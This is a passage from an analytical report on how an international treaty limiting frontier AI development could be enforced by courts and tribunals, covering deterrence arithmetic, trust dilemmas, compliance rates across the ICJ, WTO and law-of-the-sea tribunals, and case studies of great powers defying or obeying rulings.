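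The evidence is thin. Posner and Yoo excluded the two main European courts, which are independent and widely obeyed, because Europe has a political community that the rest of the world lacks. They also set aside the WTO, which they considered no more effective than the panels of its predecessor, the GATT. That left six tribunals or types of procedure, and they acknowledged that states may send easy cases to some and hard cases to others.

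Helfer and Slaughter object to these exclusions and to the omission of tribunals that private parties can use. They also point out that states keep creating independent tribunals, which would be odd if such tribunals did not serve them. They argue that states do this because a government's promise is more believable when someone outside its control will judge whether it has kept it. Ginsburg (2005), in *International Judicial Lawmaking*, adds that features Posner and Yoo criticise may help a court to develop the law, even if they make it worse at settling particular disputes.

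Helfer and Slaughter expect judges' independence to be most useful where a treaty is deep, protects a shared resource or gives rights to private parties. In their example of a shared resource, two states quarrel over migratory fish, and judges who need to please both might approve a compromise that lets both overfish at everyone else's expense. The equivalent in AI would be a settlement in which the United States and China each tolerated the other's larger training runs while the rest of the world bore the added risk.

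They concede, however, that a dependent tribunal may work as well for disputes between two states, which can already put pressure on each other directly. So an AI agreement between the United States and China might need only arbitrators whom both had chosen, while the case for an independent court would be stronger for a compute cap with many members.

Even independent judges think about whether a government will obey. If they rule against a state that then defies them, the court loses authority, but if they hold back, a violation goes unanswered. *Uncertainty and international adjudication* (Dyevre, 2019) describes how some courts test the reaction to a ruling before making it final. In 2009 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled against crucifixes in Italian classrooms. After an outcry in Italy and objections from other governments, the Court's Grand Chamber reversed the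 ruling in 2011. The ICJ has no second stage of this kind, so in an AI case against a great power its judges would have to guess how that state would react.

### How large a penalty would have to be

This example uses invented numbers. A state secretly breaks a compute limit and gains *b* a month. After *T* months a tribunal rules, and with probability *p* it proves the breach. If it does, the gain stops and the state loses *c* a month from then on, which can include lost trade, lost access to chips and damage to its reputation. If the tribunal fails to prove the breach, the gain continues.

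The government values next month's gains and losses slightly less than this month's, by a discount factor *d*. At *d* = 0.98, something a year away counts for about 78% of what it would count for today. A gain of *b* every month for ever is then worth *b* + *bd* + *bd*² + …, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *d*). The value of cheating has two parts:

- Before the ruling, the violator collects *b*(1 − *d*ᵀ)/(1 − *d*).
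- After the ruling, it expects *d*ᵀ[(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*]/(1 − *d*), because it keeps the gain if the tribunal fails and pays the penalty if the tribunal succeeds.

Adding the two and multiplying by (1 − *d*) gives *b*(1 − *pd*ᵀ) − *c*(*pd*ᵀ). Cheating does not pay when this is negative, that is, when

*c*/*b* > (1 − *pd*ᵀ)/(*pd*ᵀ).

The government expects to be punished for a share *pd*ᵀ of the future, as it values the future today, and to enjoy the gain for the rest. A slow tribunal or weak evidence reduces *pd*ᵀ, so the monthly penalty has to be larger. The table shows the smallest monthly penalty that deters, as a multiple of the monthly gain, with *d* = 0.98.

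| Months until the ruling | 80% chance of proving the breach | 50% chance of proving the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 48 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

If a case took seven years, as *The Gambia v. Myanmar* did, the penalty would have to be nearly six times the gain, even with an 80% chance of proof.

The example assumes that other states keep up the penalty forever, which makes deterrence easier. If they stopped after five years, the figure of 2.3 would rise to about 3.3. More patient governments are easier to deter. A penalty of about 0.6 times the gain would deter a government with a monthly discount factor of 0.995, even if the ruling took 48 months.

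### If the violator gains a lasting lead

In an AI race, delay might make the penalty impossible to impose. Suppose that before the ruling the violator builds systems so powerful that other states can no longer punish it, or no longer dare to. It then keeps *b* every month whatever the judges decide, so cheating is worth *b*/(1 − *d*). That value doesn't depend on the penalty *c*, so a larger penalty on paper wouldn't make cheating less attractive.

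A government might think such a lead possible but not certain. If *q* is the probability that the lead arrives before the ruling, the tribunal's chance of imposing the penalty falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*). With a 48-month case and an 80% chance of proof, the necessary penalty rises from 2.3 to 5.6 times the gain if *q* is one half, and to about 32 times if *q* is nine tenths. These figures are based on a lead worth no more than the original monthly gain, and a real one could be worth far more.

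The pace of the AI industry makes slow rulings a serious problem. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and reports that the fastest frontier data centre took around four months to build. A violator could build a data centre, train a model there and overtake its rival before a tribunal had finished reading the written arguments. Finke also recommends letting parties withdraw from a compute treaty at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Withdrawal would not excuse an earlier breach, but it would let a state lawfully resume large training runs well before most cases ended.

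Other arrangements could cut off a violator's gains sooner. Under some proposals that Finke describes, the parties would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. If this worked, a violator would have little to gain and the size of the penalty would hardly matter. But each government would be giving its rivals the power to shut down some of its most valuable computers.

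### Whether a state would want to cheat at all

The formula assumes that cheating brings a gain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute this for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual argument for racing is that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this same assumption is a reason not to race. If the advantage were that great, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would also be disastrous. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would hold enough power to overthrow their own country's political order.

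Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. A treaty would then need little enforcement, and its inspections could be far from perfect.

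The result depends on the score a state gets for racing alone. If that score were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would comply. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the parties would need penalties again.

The argument therefore works only if a government believes that a race carries a substantial risk of war, loss of control or political collapse, and that winning would not make up for that risk. The government must also put its own survival first and believe that its rival sees things in much the same way.

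Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how sure a state may need to be that its rival will hold back. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. A treaty would have to bring the estimate for China below 10% to make restraint the better choice. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 1% would need to be more than 99% sure that China would not build one.

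President Trump's remark in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" suggests that his government does not hold these beliefs, or does not trust China to share them. The argument also applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A state that skipped safety tests on a more ordinary model might gain several months on its competitors without expecting a catastrophe, and the deterrence formula would still apply to that state.

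Their argument still leaves a role for enforcement. They suggest that fear of a conflict with rivals may be "enforcement enough", but this relies on retaliation in its most dangerous form. A government that attacked a data centre because it wrongly believed superintelligence was being built there could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. In a trust dilemma, a tribunal or inspectorate might do most good by quickly establishing that an accused state had kept its promise.

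## How often states obey international judgments

Published estimates of the share of international rulings that governments obey range from about half to nearly all. Much of the difference comes from which rulings researchers included, how long they waited before judging compliance, and how they counted partial compliance. These choices also affect how far the figures apply to AI.

### Final judgments of the International Court of Justice

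Constanze Schulte's book *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) covers every decision that obliged a state to do something, from the *Corfu Channel* case in the late 1940s to a 2002 judgment about a Belgian arrest warrant. According to Garay and colleagues, Schulte found that states had openly and wilfully disregarded only a few judgments. These came from four disputes, over British warships mined off Albania, Iceland's fishing limits, the American hostages in Tehran and US support for rebels in Nicaragua. Even in these disputes, the losing state later complied in part or events made the judgment less important. But open defiance is a narrow category, since a government can welcome a judgment and then do very little to carry it out.

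*Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) used a stricter test: a state had to accept the judgment as final and make a reasonable effort, in good faith, to carry it out. By this test, states fully complied with about 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and about 60% from 1987 to 2004.

The later figure is based on fourteen judgments, so reclassifying one would change it by about seven percentage points. In at least two of the fourteen, the Court had rejected the claim, so the losing side had nothing to carry out. Information was also poor, and where Paulson found little evidence and no public complaint, he assumed that the state had complied.

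Other estimates from the period are more positive. Aloysius Llamzon, in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007), concluded that almost all the Court's decisions had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance", and that no state had openly defied a final judgment since the Nicaragua case. In 2014 Joan Donoghue, then a judge on the Court, put the compliance rate at perhaps three quarters, but added that it depended on how one classified various situations.

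The compliance rate can vary widely depending on how judgments are classified. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* classifies 18 of the Court's 20 final judgments from roughly the decade to 2023. States complied fully with five, partly with four and not at all with four, while the other five imposed no obligation. If only full compliance counts, states obeyed 38% of the rulings that required something. Including partial compliance raises the rate to 69%, and also counting the rulings that required nothing as obeyed raises it to 78%.

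Webb also rates compliance generously in some cases. The Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in five yearly instalments, and Webb lists the case under full compliance because Uganda had paid the first.

*Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) reports the highest rate. It examines 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, and counts a ruling as obeyed if both sides accepted and implemented it. States obeyed 28 of them, three after further litigation. The exception was a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Democracy made no visible difference, since states carried out all nine rulings between two non-democracies and all five between a democracy and a non-democracy. This is mildly encouraging for a treaty between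 the United States and China, at least for rulings on something like a boundary.

The choice of subject explains much of this near-perfect record. The sample covers only territorial, river and maritime claims, so it excludes *Corfu Channel*, the Tehran hostages case and Nicaragua. It includes the Icelandic fishing cases, but Mitchell and Hensel count them as obeyed, whereas Schulte saw defiance. Mitchell and Hensel also count the Libya-Chad and Cameroon-Nigeria border rulings as obeyed, although Webb lists both among the judgments that earlier studies found had met with less compliance. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Cameroon and Nigeria reached a comprehensive settlement in 2006, two years after Paulson's article.

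### Urgent orders

States obey provisional measures much less reliably. Schulte called the record "far from satisfactory" in 2004. Matei Alexianu, an American lawyer, estimated in 2023 that compliance was about 50% and falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) gives a similar figure for orders since 2001, when the Court ruled that they are binding. Vosloo's *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024) records what states did in response to individual orders from May 1947 to the end of 2023.

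Compliance was far below average in a group of cases that each arose from an armed conflict or a military campaign against civilians. Garay and colleagues find that Myanmar, Russia and Israel largely ignored the orders in the recent cases under the Genocide Convention, and that Azerbaijan failed to comply with several, if not all, of the five orders that followed Armenia's 2021 lawsuit over racial discrimination.

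Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* attributes 15 of 26 recent orders to the Security Council's paralysis or lack of interest. When the Council does nothing about a war, the state under attack may have no alternative to the Court, so the Court receives the disputes in which its orders are least likely to work.

A disobeyed order can still have effects that a compliance rate misses. In *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, written soon after the Court's first order in South Africa's case over Gaza, Alexianu (2024) noted that Israel's attorney general warned just before the hearings that calls to harm civilians might be criminal, and that Israel later declassified documents to defend its conduct. Alexianu also expected the order to help people outside Israel who wanted to restrict its supplies, such as human rights groups in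 the Netherlands suing to stop exports of aircraft parts.

Alexianu concedes that similar pressure on Russia after 2022 did not end the war, but thinks it would work better on a country that depends on its allies. By the same reasoning, an order to suspend an AI project would have more effect on a state that imports its chips or chip-making equipment than on one that makes its own.

### Published compliance reports

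Robert Jennings, an ICJ judge, remarked in the 1990s that the Court publishes its proceedings in "lavish detail" but that it is "not at all easy to find out what happened afterwards". Since 2 February 2026 the Court has had a rule that should make it easier to find out what happens after it orders provisional measures.

In December 2025, the Court amended Article 78 of its Rules, which had provided only that it could ask the parties for information about how they were implementing an order. The new text allows it to request a report by a set deadline. It must then consult the parties and publish all or part of the report "as soon as possible", unless a party objects and the Court decides against publication.

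The Court had often asked for reports but had almost never published them. On 12 January 2026, three weeks before the new rule took effect, it released all twelve reports that Myanmar had submitted since 2020, which total almost 1,600 pages. It also released The Gambia's comments on them.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, states have filed every compliance report the Court has ordered, but have obeyed only about half the orders themselves. Myanmar, for example, filed all twelve of its reports, although Garay and colleagues count the order it was reporting on among those largely ignored.

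Publishing a government's reports on provisional measures might make it more careful, since journalists, other states and UN investigators can compare its account with what they know. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) warns that a government that expects publicity may instead stop filing reports or write them as propaganda. The new rule also gives the opposing party no express right to publish a reply.

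Secrecy would be a serious problem in an AI case. A useful report on a suspended training run would describe the data centre, the chips and perhaps the model's abilities, which both the government and the developer would want to keep from rivals. Neither party objected to publication in the Myanmar case, so nobody yet knows how readily the Court will overrule an objection. The Court has never published written pleadings against a party's express wishes, which is not a promising precedent.

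### Trade, the sea and human rights

The World Trade Organization has had far more disputes than the ICJ. *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020) counts 623 between 1995 and mid-2020, with a separate dispute for each complaining government. A losing member gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law or practice. If the parties cannot agree on the period, an arbitrator sets it, usually at no more than fifteen months. The winner can then challenge the changes as inadequate, a process that may take much longer.

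Yildirim's (2019) *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* records the law, regulation or settlement with which each losing government responded to rulings between 1995 and 2016. The European Union or the United States was the defendant in 88 entries. The dataset marks eight of these as non-compliance, which gives a compliance rate of 91%. Another nine list no implementing measure, sometimes because the parties had only begun a dialogue. If those nine are also counted as non-compliance, the rate is 81%.

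The dataset counts each complainant separately, which also affects the result. Eight governments complained about the steel tariffs that President George W. Bush imposed in March 2002, so the single proclamation that lifted them in December 2003 counts as eight successes. Four of the dataset's eight failures come from one long dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. The dataset also records very late settlements as compliance, such as the EU's 2009 settlement of a case over its banana imports that it had lost in 1997.

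Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, uses a simpler measure. He assumes that a dissatisfied winner will start a compliance case or ask for permission to retaliate, and if the winner does neither, he counts the loser as having complied. By May 2017, the WTO had received 524 ordinary complaints and 56 about compliance. The assumption is reasonable for large economies, but a small country may decide that another case is not worth the cost. The measure would then count the loser as having complied even if it had not.

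Tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have an even better record. Webb examined fifteen final rulings and found that states appeared to have complied with all but the 2016 South China Sea award, which China rejected. Webb suggests that these disputes are often technical and limited to one issue, such as where a maritime boundary runs or whether a coastal state must release a ship. The parties can also choose among several kinds of tribunal. Again, some rulings required no action, as in the *Louisa* case, where the tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction.

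Regional human rights systems supervise compliance more continuously. In Europe, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, monitors each case until it is satisfied with the state's response, which can take years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on prisoner voting was unlawful, and the Committee closed the case in 2018, after the government had let a small number of prisoners vote.

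The Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds hearings on compliance and often orders several remedies in one judgment. Latin American governments have paid compensation far more readily than they have prosecuted the soldiers and police officers responsible for abuses.

| Rulings | Who counted | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ decisions, late 1940s to 2002 | Schulte | No open and wilful disregard | Defiance in four disputes |
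| ICJ decisions, 1946–1987 and 1987–2004 | Paulson | Accepting the judgment and performing it in good faith | About 80%, then 60% |
| ICJ decisions to 2007 | Llamzon | Substantial performance | Almost all |
| ICJ judgments to 2014 | Donoghue | A judge's overall impression | About 75% |
| 13 ICJ judgments that required action, about 2013–2023 | Webb | Full performance, or full and partial together | 38% or 69% |
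| 29 territorial, river and maritime rulings, 1923–2007 | Mitchell and Hensel | Both sides eventually carry out the ruling | 97% |
| 15 law of the sea rulings, 2004–2020 | Webb | Apparent performance or a settlement | 93% |
| 88 WTO entries with the EU or US as defendant, 1995–2016 | Yildirim | No mark of non-compliance, or a named response | 91% or 81% |
| ICJ provisional measures, since 2001 | Völkerrechtsblog | Doing what the order requires | About 50% |
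| ICJ orders to file a compliance report | Völkerrechtsblog | Filing the report | 100% |

### Which disputes reach a court

Because a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on states' consent, governments can keep many of the disputes they care about most away from judges. This selection can raise the compliance rate without making states any more willing to obey judgments.

Suppose 100 disputes arise. In 60, the loser would give up little, and governments obey 90% of the rulings in such disputes. In the other 40, the stakes are high, and governments obey only 20% of the rulings. The overall compliance rate then depends on which disputes end in a ruling.

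| What reaches the court | Low-stakes rulings | High-stakes rulings | Obeyed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dispute | 60 | 40 | 62 | 62% |
| Mostly low-stakes disputes | 50 | 5 | 46 | 84% |
| More high-stakes disputes than before | 30 | 25 | 32 | 58% |
| Few low-stakes disputes, because most settle | 10 | 40 | 17 | 34% |

A court's compliance rate could fall from 84% to 58% without any government changing its behaviour if the court began to receive more high-stakes cases. A similar shift may explain the drop that Paulson found after 1987. Garay and colleagues conclude that compliance has declined, but they note that weaker states now sue more often and that any party to a treaty may be able to sue over human rights violations. Both changes bring in disputes where the losing government is more likely to resist the judgment.

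Judges also affect which cases reach judgment. Llamzon speculates that compliance improved after the Nicaragua case because the ICJ became more cautious about accepting jurisdiction. Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, members could adopt a panel's report only if the losing party did not block it.

By contrast, a tribunal's compliance record will understate how well the whole system works if governments settle the easy disputes themselves. According to Reich, about a fifth of WTO consultations produce an agreed solution.

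How a state consented to a court's jurisdiction may also affect whether it obeys. Posner and Yoo's figures for the ICJ suggest that states obey more often when they agreed to let judges hear that kind of dispute. But Webb reports that earlier studies of the ICJ found little or no connection between the basis of consent and compliance. A dispute clause in an AI treaty might therefore give a court jurisdiction without making states more likely to obey its judgments.

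All these rates also leave out breaches that never lead to a formal case. In *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases*, Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa (1993) caution that formal disputes were "only the tip" of the GATT legal system, because very little day-to-day government conduct came before a panel. An even larger share of breaches would probably go unchallenged in AI, because a foreign government might not notice an illegal training run, whereas an exporter usually notices a new tariff.

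### What the ruling demands

A judgment may contain several orders, and governments tend to carry out the easiest ones. A court might order a state to pay a victim, publish the judgment, amend a law and prosecute the officials responsible. The prosecution may matter most to the victim's family, but if the state does everything else, a researcher who counts orders will report 75% compliance, while one who counts only fully executed judgments will report zero.

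At the WTO, the United States has also complied more readily when officials could act without Congress. They could remove many anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad unusually cheaply, by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. Of the six US entries that Yildirim marks as non-compliance, four concern acts of Congress on trademarks, online gambling and meat labels, and the other two concern aircraft subsidies. A ruling that required the United States to regulate private AI developers might also need new legislation, so a president who wanted to comply might be unable to do so alone.

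National courts can also undo compliance after it has begun. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Italy's parliament passed a law to stop such claims, but in 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court held that the ICJ's ruling conflicted with victims' right to a remedy. A study of compliance would therefore have counted the case as a success in 2013 but a failure in 2015. A developer told to stop a training run to comply with an international judgment could also bring a constitutional challenge.

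If a judgment is worded unclearly, states can disagree about whether it has been obeyed. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan fishing boats and naval vessels in Nicaragua's waters. Colombian representatives replied that the judges had never told their navy to leave. Similarly, a government ordered to "suspend frontier training" could argue that its developers were still allowed to fine-tune a model they had already trained. Judges could reduce this problem by specifying the data centre, the permitted amount of compute and the date work must stop.

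Even when a state clearly complies, the judgment may have little to do with it. The ICJ found in 2011 that Greece had broken an agreement by objecting to NATO admitting the country now called North Macedonia. Webb counts Greece's ratification of that country's membership in February 2019 as compliance. But by then the country had agreed to change its name, which settled the dispute behind Greece's objection. The negotiations over the name probably explain the ratification better than the ruling does.

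### Where an AI ruling would fit

An order to halt a large training run would most resemble the provisional measures in the table, especially those issued during armed conflicts. In a typical boundary case, by contrast, both governments want a settled border, and even the loser gets one. Officials can mark the line on a map, and each side can see whether the other has withdrawn its troops.

If judges ordered a government to stop an AI programme before deciding who was right, that government might gain nothing from the case. Its opponent would have brought the claim, and obeying would mean giving up something it considered important to national security. Other states might also be unable to tell whether it had obeyed.

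Half is therefore probably too optimistic as a starting estimate of compliance, because it averages conflict orders with milder ones. States may be more willing to pause a training run than to abandon a war, since they would give up less and engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later. A state would also find it easier to pause if its rivals had to do the same under inspection. But no court has tested this, and the recent conflict cases are a poor precedent.

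Other AI rulings would resemble cases in different rows of the table. If two governments disagreed in good faith about whether a second training run counted towards a compute limit, the dispute would be technical and narrow, like many law of the sea cases. If a tribunal only ordered a government to report on a developer's safety tests, the ICJ's experience suggests that it would probably receive a report, but it would still need a way to check whether the report was true.

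## What great powers did when they lost

Most of the leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so what those two governments do after losing a case matters more than the average compliance rate across all states. Russia and the United Kingdom can also veto enforcement in the Security Council, so their cases are useful additions to a short record. These are famous disputes, not a random sample, so they show how great powers can behave but not how often they behave that way.

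### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the CIA armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped to mine the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the ICJ on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, expecting the case, the Reagan administration had announced that US acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance, and the judges ruled that it was bound by that promise.

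On 10 May 1984 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop blocking access to Nicaragua's ports. In its final judgment in June 1986, the Court found that the United States had used force unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and ordered it to stop at once and pay reparation (official ICJ case overview, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*).

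The United States had already announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case, and in October it ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the United States said it would still go to the Court where a treaty required it to. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, eleven members voted in favour and the United States vetoed the resolution. Congress had meanwhile approved $100 million for the Contras.

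Congress cut off military aid in 1988. Two years later Nicaraguans elected a government friendlier to Washington. The new government dropped the case in September 1991, and the United States never paid reparations. In its letter to the Court, Nicaragua cited agreements with the United States on Nicaragua's economic development, according to *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017).

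### Mexicans on American death rows

Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell that person about the right to contact a consulate. In January 2003 Mexico sued the United States at the ICJ on behalf of more than fifty Mexicans on death row, most of whom had not been told of this right by the police. The Court had jurisdiction under an optional protocol to the convention, which the United States had earlier used to sue Iran over the Tehran hostages.

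The Court ruled for Mexico in *Avena* in March 2004. It found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of the prisoners in time. American courts had to review whether the failure had affected the convictions and sentences, but they did not have to free anyone.

President George W. Bush told state courts in February 2005 to carry out the ruling. A week later his government withdrew from the protocol so that no country could bring another such case. Texas refused to follow the president's instruction. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally but did not bind American courts without an act of Congress, and that the president could not change this alone. Texas executed José Medellín that August, a few weeks after the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent it.

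Congress never passed the necessary law, and Texas executed several more of the prisoners over the next decade. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring each party to pass its implementing law before it joins. That would make the treaty harder to ratify, particularly in the United States.

### The South China Sea

China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground west of the Philippines, in 2012. In January 2013 the Philippines started an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. The Philippines challenged China's "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea, and China's conduct inside it. China refused to take part. *Unmasking decade-long farce of so-called South China Sea arbitration case* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, repeats the official argument that the real dispute was about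 sovereignty, which the convention does not regulate, and that in 2006 China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory arbitration.

The convention allowed the tribunal to proceed without China but required it to satisfy itself that the claims were well founded before ruling. The tribunal appointed its own technical experts and obtained old survey data from British and French archives, according to *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case. In July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the line. They also found that it had unlawfully kept Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal and built an artificial island in the Philippines' economic zone. The construction had destroyed evidence of the disputed reefs'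 natural state.

The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal because the convention lets states exclude disputes over military activities from arbitration. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a government would have a reason to describe a suspicious training run as military.

China declared the award void, but for a time its conduct moved somewhat closer to what the award required. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines two weeks before the award, did not press it and sought closer ties with Beijing. In October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipinos fish around Scarborough Shoal again.

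The improvement did not last. Fishermen interviewed for The Straits Times' *A decade after historic ruling, Filipino fishermen say China drove them away* (2026) described water cannon and cut anchor lines, and some had stopped going to the shoal years earlier. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) counted 516 Chinese coast guard ship-days there in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026, where a ship-day is one ship present for one day. China's ambassador in Manila called the award "thoroughly illegal" on its tenth anniversary (Chen, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*, 2026). That September, the Philippines accused Chinese ships of hindering a mission to resupply a military outpost on a disputed shoal, the first such incident since 2024 (Venzon, *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission*, 2026).

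### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention in 2022, arguing that the treaty gave it a right not to be attacked on a false charge of genocide. On 16 March the ICJ voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately.

Russia had stayed away from the hearing and ignored the order. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, defended this in a Security Council speech that the legal scholar Gapsa analyses. Nebenzia said the Court lacked jurisdiction and had given in to political pressure, then pointed to the American refusal to comply in the Nicaragua case and to Britain's conduct over the Chagos Islands.

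Russia later came to The Hague to contest jurisdiction, and the February 2024 ruling decided the most important point in its favor by leaving the lawfulness of the invasion out of the case. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in September 2025, according to Garay and colleagues.

### Steel tariffs and rare earths

In the two WTO cases, the losers complied quickly. The first concerned President Bush's steel tariffs of March 2002, which reached 30%. Eight governments, including the EU, Japan and China, complained that the United States had not shown, as WTO rules required, that a surge of imports was harming its industry. They won, and the United States lost its appeal in November 2003.

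The EU threatened to impose tariffs from mid-December on about $2.2 billion of American exports, and chose goods such as Florida orange juice from states that Bush needed in the 2004 election. American manufacturers that bought steel were also lobbying against the steel tariffs. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, sixteen months early, and announced that they had served their purpose. The United States owed nothing for the 21 months in which they had applied, because WTO remedies don't compensate for past harm. If an AI treaty had the same kind of remedy, a state that broke it could keep whatever it had gained before the ruling.

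China's case concerned rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China mined more than 90% of the world's supply and limited exports through quotas and duties. The United States, the EU and Japan complained in 2012. China answered that it was conserving resources and protecting the environment, but the WTO's judges found in 2014 that the limits favoured Chinese manufacturers over foreign ones. China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May. China lost little by complying, since foreign buyers had not been using up the quotas.

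Neither government gave up the underlying policy for good. In 2018 President Trump imposed new steel tariffs, this time citing national security. A WTO panel rejected that justification in 2022, and the Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to review it. Trump doubled the tariffs to 50% in 2025. China introduced export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, also citing national security, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

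### The Arctic Sunrise

In September 2013 Russian forces boarded the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship registered in the Netherlands, after activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform. They detained the thirty people on board, and prosecutors at first charged them with piracy. The Netherlands began an arbitration under the law of the sea convention and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an urgent order. In November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the detainees in return for a bond of €3.6 million.

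Russia rejected the tribunal's jurisdiction and did not attend. But its courts were already granting the crew bail, and in December parliament passed an amnesty that covered them. Russia released the ship the following summer. It never described these steps as compliance, and it may have acted mainly to avoid bad publicity before the February 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

The arbitrators later found that the boarding was unlawful and in 2017 ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million. Russia refused at first, but in 2019 it paid half, €2.7 million, in a settlement with the Dutch government. It did not accept the award.

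### The Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed up to 2,000 inhabitants to make room for an American base on Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue without British consent, so it persuaded the General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. In its 2019 opinion, the court found that the separation had been unlawful and called on Britain to leave.

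Britain said the opinion was not binding and ignored the General Assembly's six-month deadline to leave. Pressure still grew in 2021, when a law of the sea tribunal treated Mauritian sovereignty as settled and the UN's postal agency stopped recognising the territory's stamps. Negotiations began in 2022 and led to a treaty in May 2025. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia under the treaty for at least 99 years, at a minimum of £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

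The treaty has not taken effect. The Trump administration welcomed it at first, but in January 2026 the president called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY", and the British bill to implement it ran out of time in May. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) attributes the American reversal to disputes with Britain over Greenland and the use of the base against Iran. In September the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, conceded that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". The two prime ministers have since agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Britain has formally accepted most of what the Court advised but still administers the islands.

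### How the two groups differ

| Case and result | What obeying would cost | What refusing would cost | Who at home favoured obeying | Prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua: refused | Giving up a proxy war | Criticism at the UN | Many members of Congress | General declaration |
| *Avena*: mostly refused | Court reviews for 51 prisoners | Some risk to Americans arrested abroad | The president, but not Texas | Optional protocol |
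| South China Sea: refused | Control of disputed waters | Closer ties between Manila and Washington | Nobody visible | Law of the sea convention, with exclusions |
| Ukraine: refused | Abandoning an invasion | Little beyond the sanctions already imposed for the war | Nobody with power | Genocide Convention |
| Steel: obeyed | Sixteen months of tariffs | EU tariffs on $2.2 billion of exports | Manufacturers that bought steel | WTO membership |
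| Rare earths: obeyed | Quotas that buyers did not fill | Possible tariffs from three large economies | Unclear | WTO membership |
| *Arctic Sunrise*: partly obeyed | Thirty detainees, a ship and some money | Bad publicity before the Olympics | Unclear | Law of the sea convention |
| Chagos: agreed but not carried out | Sovereignty and rent, but not the base | Growing legal doubt about the base | The government | None |

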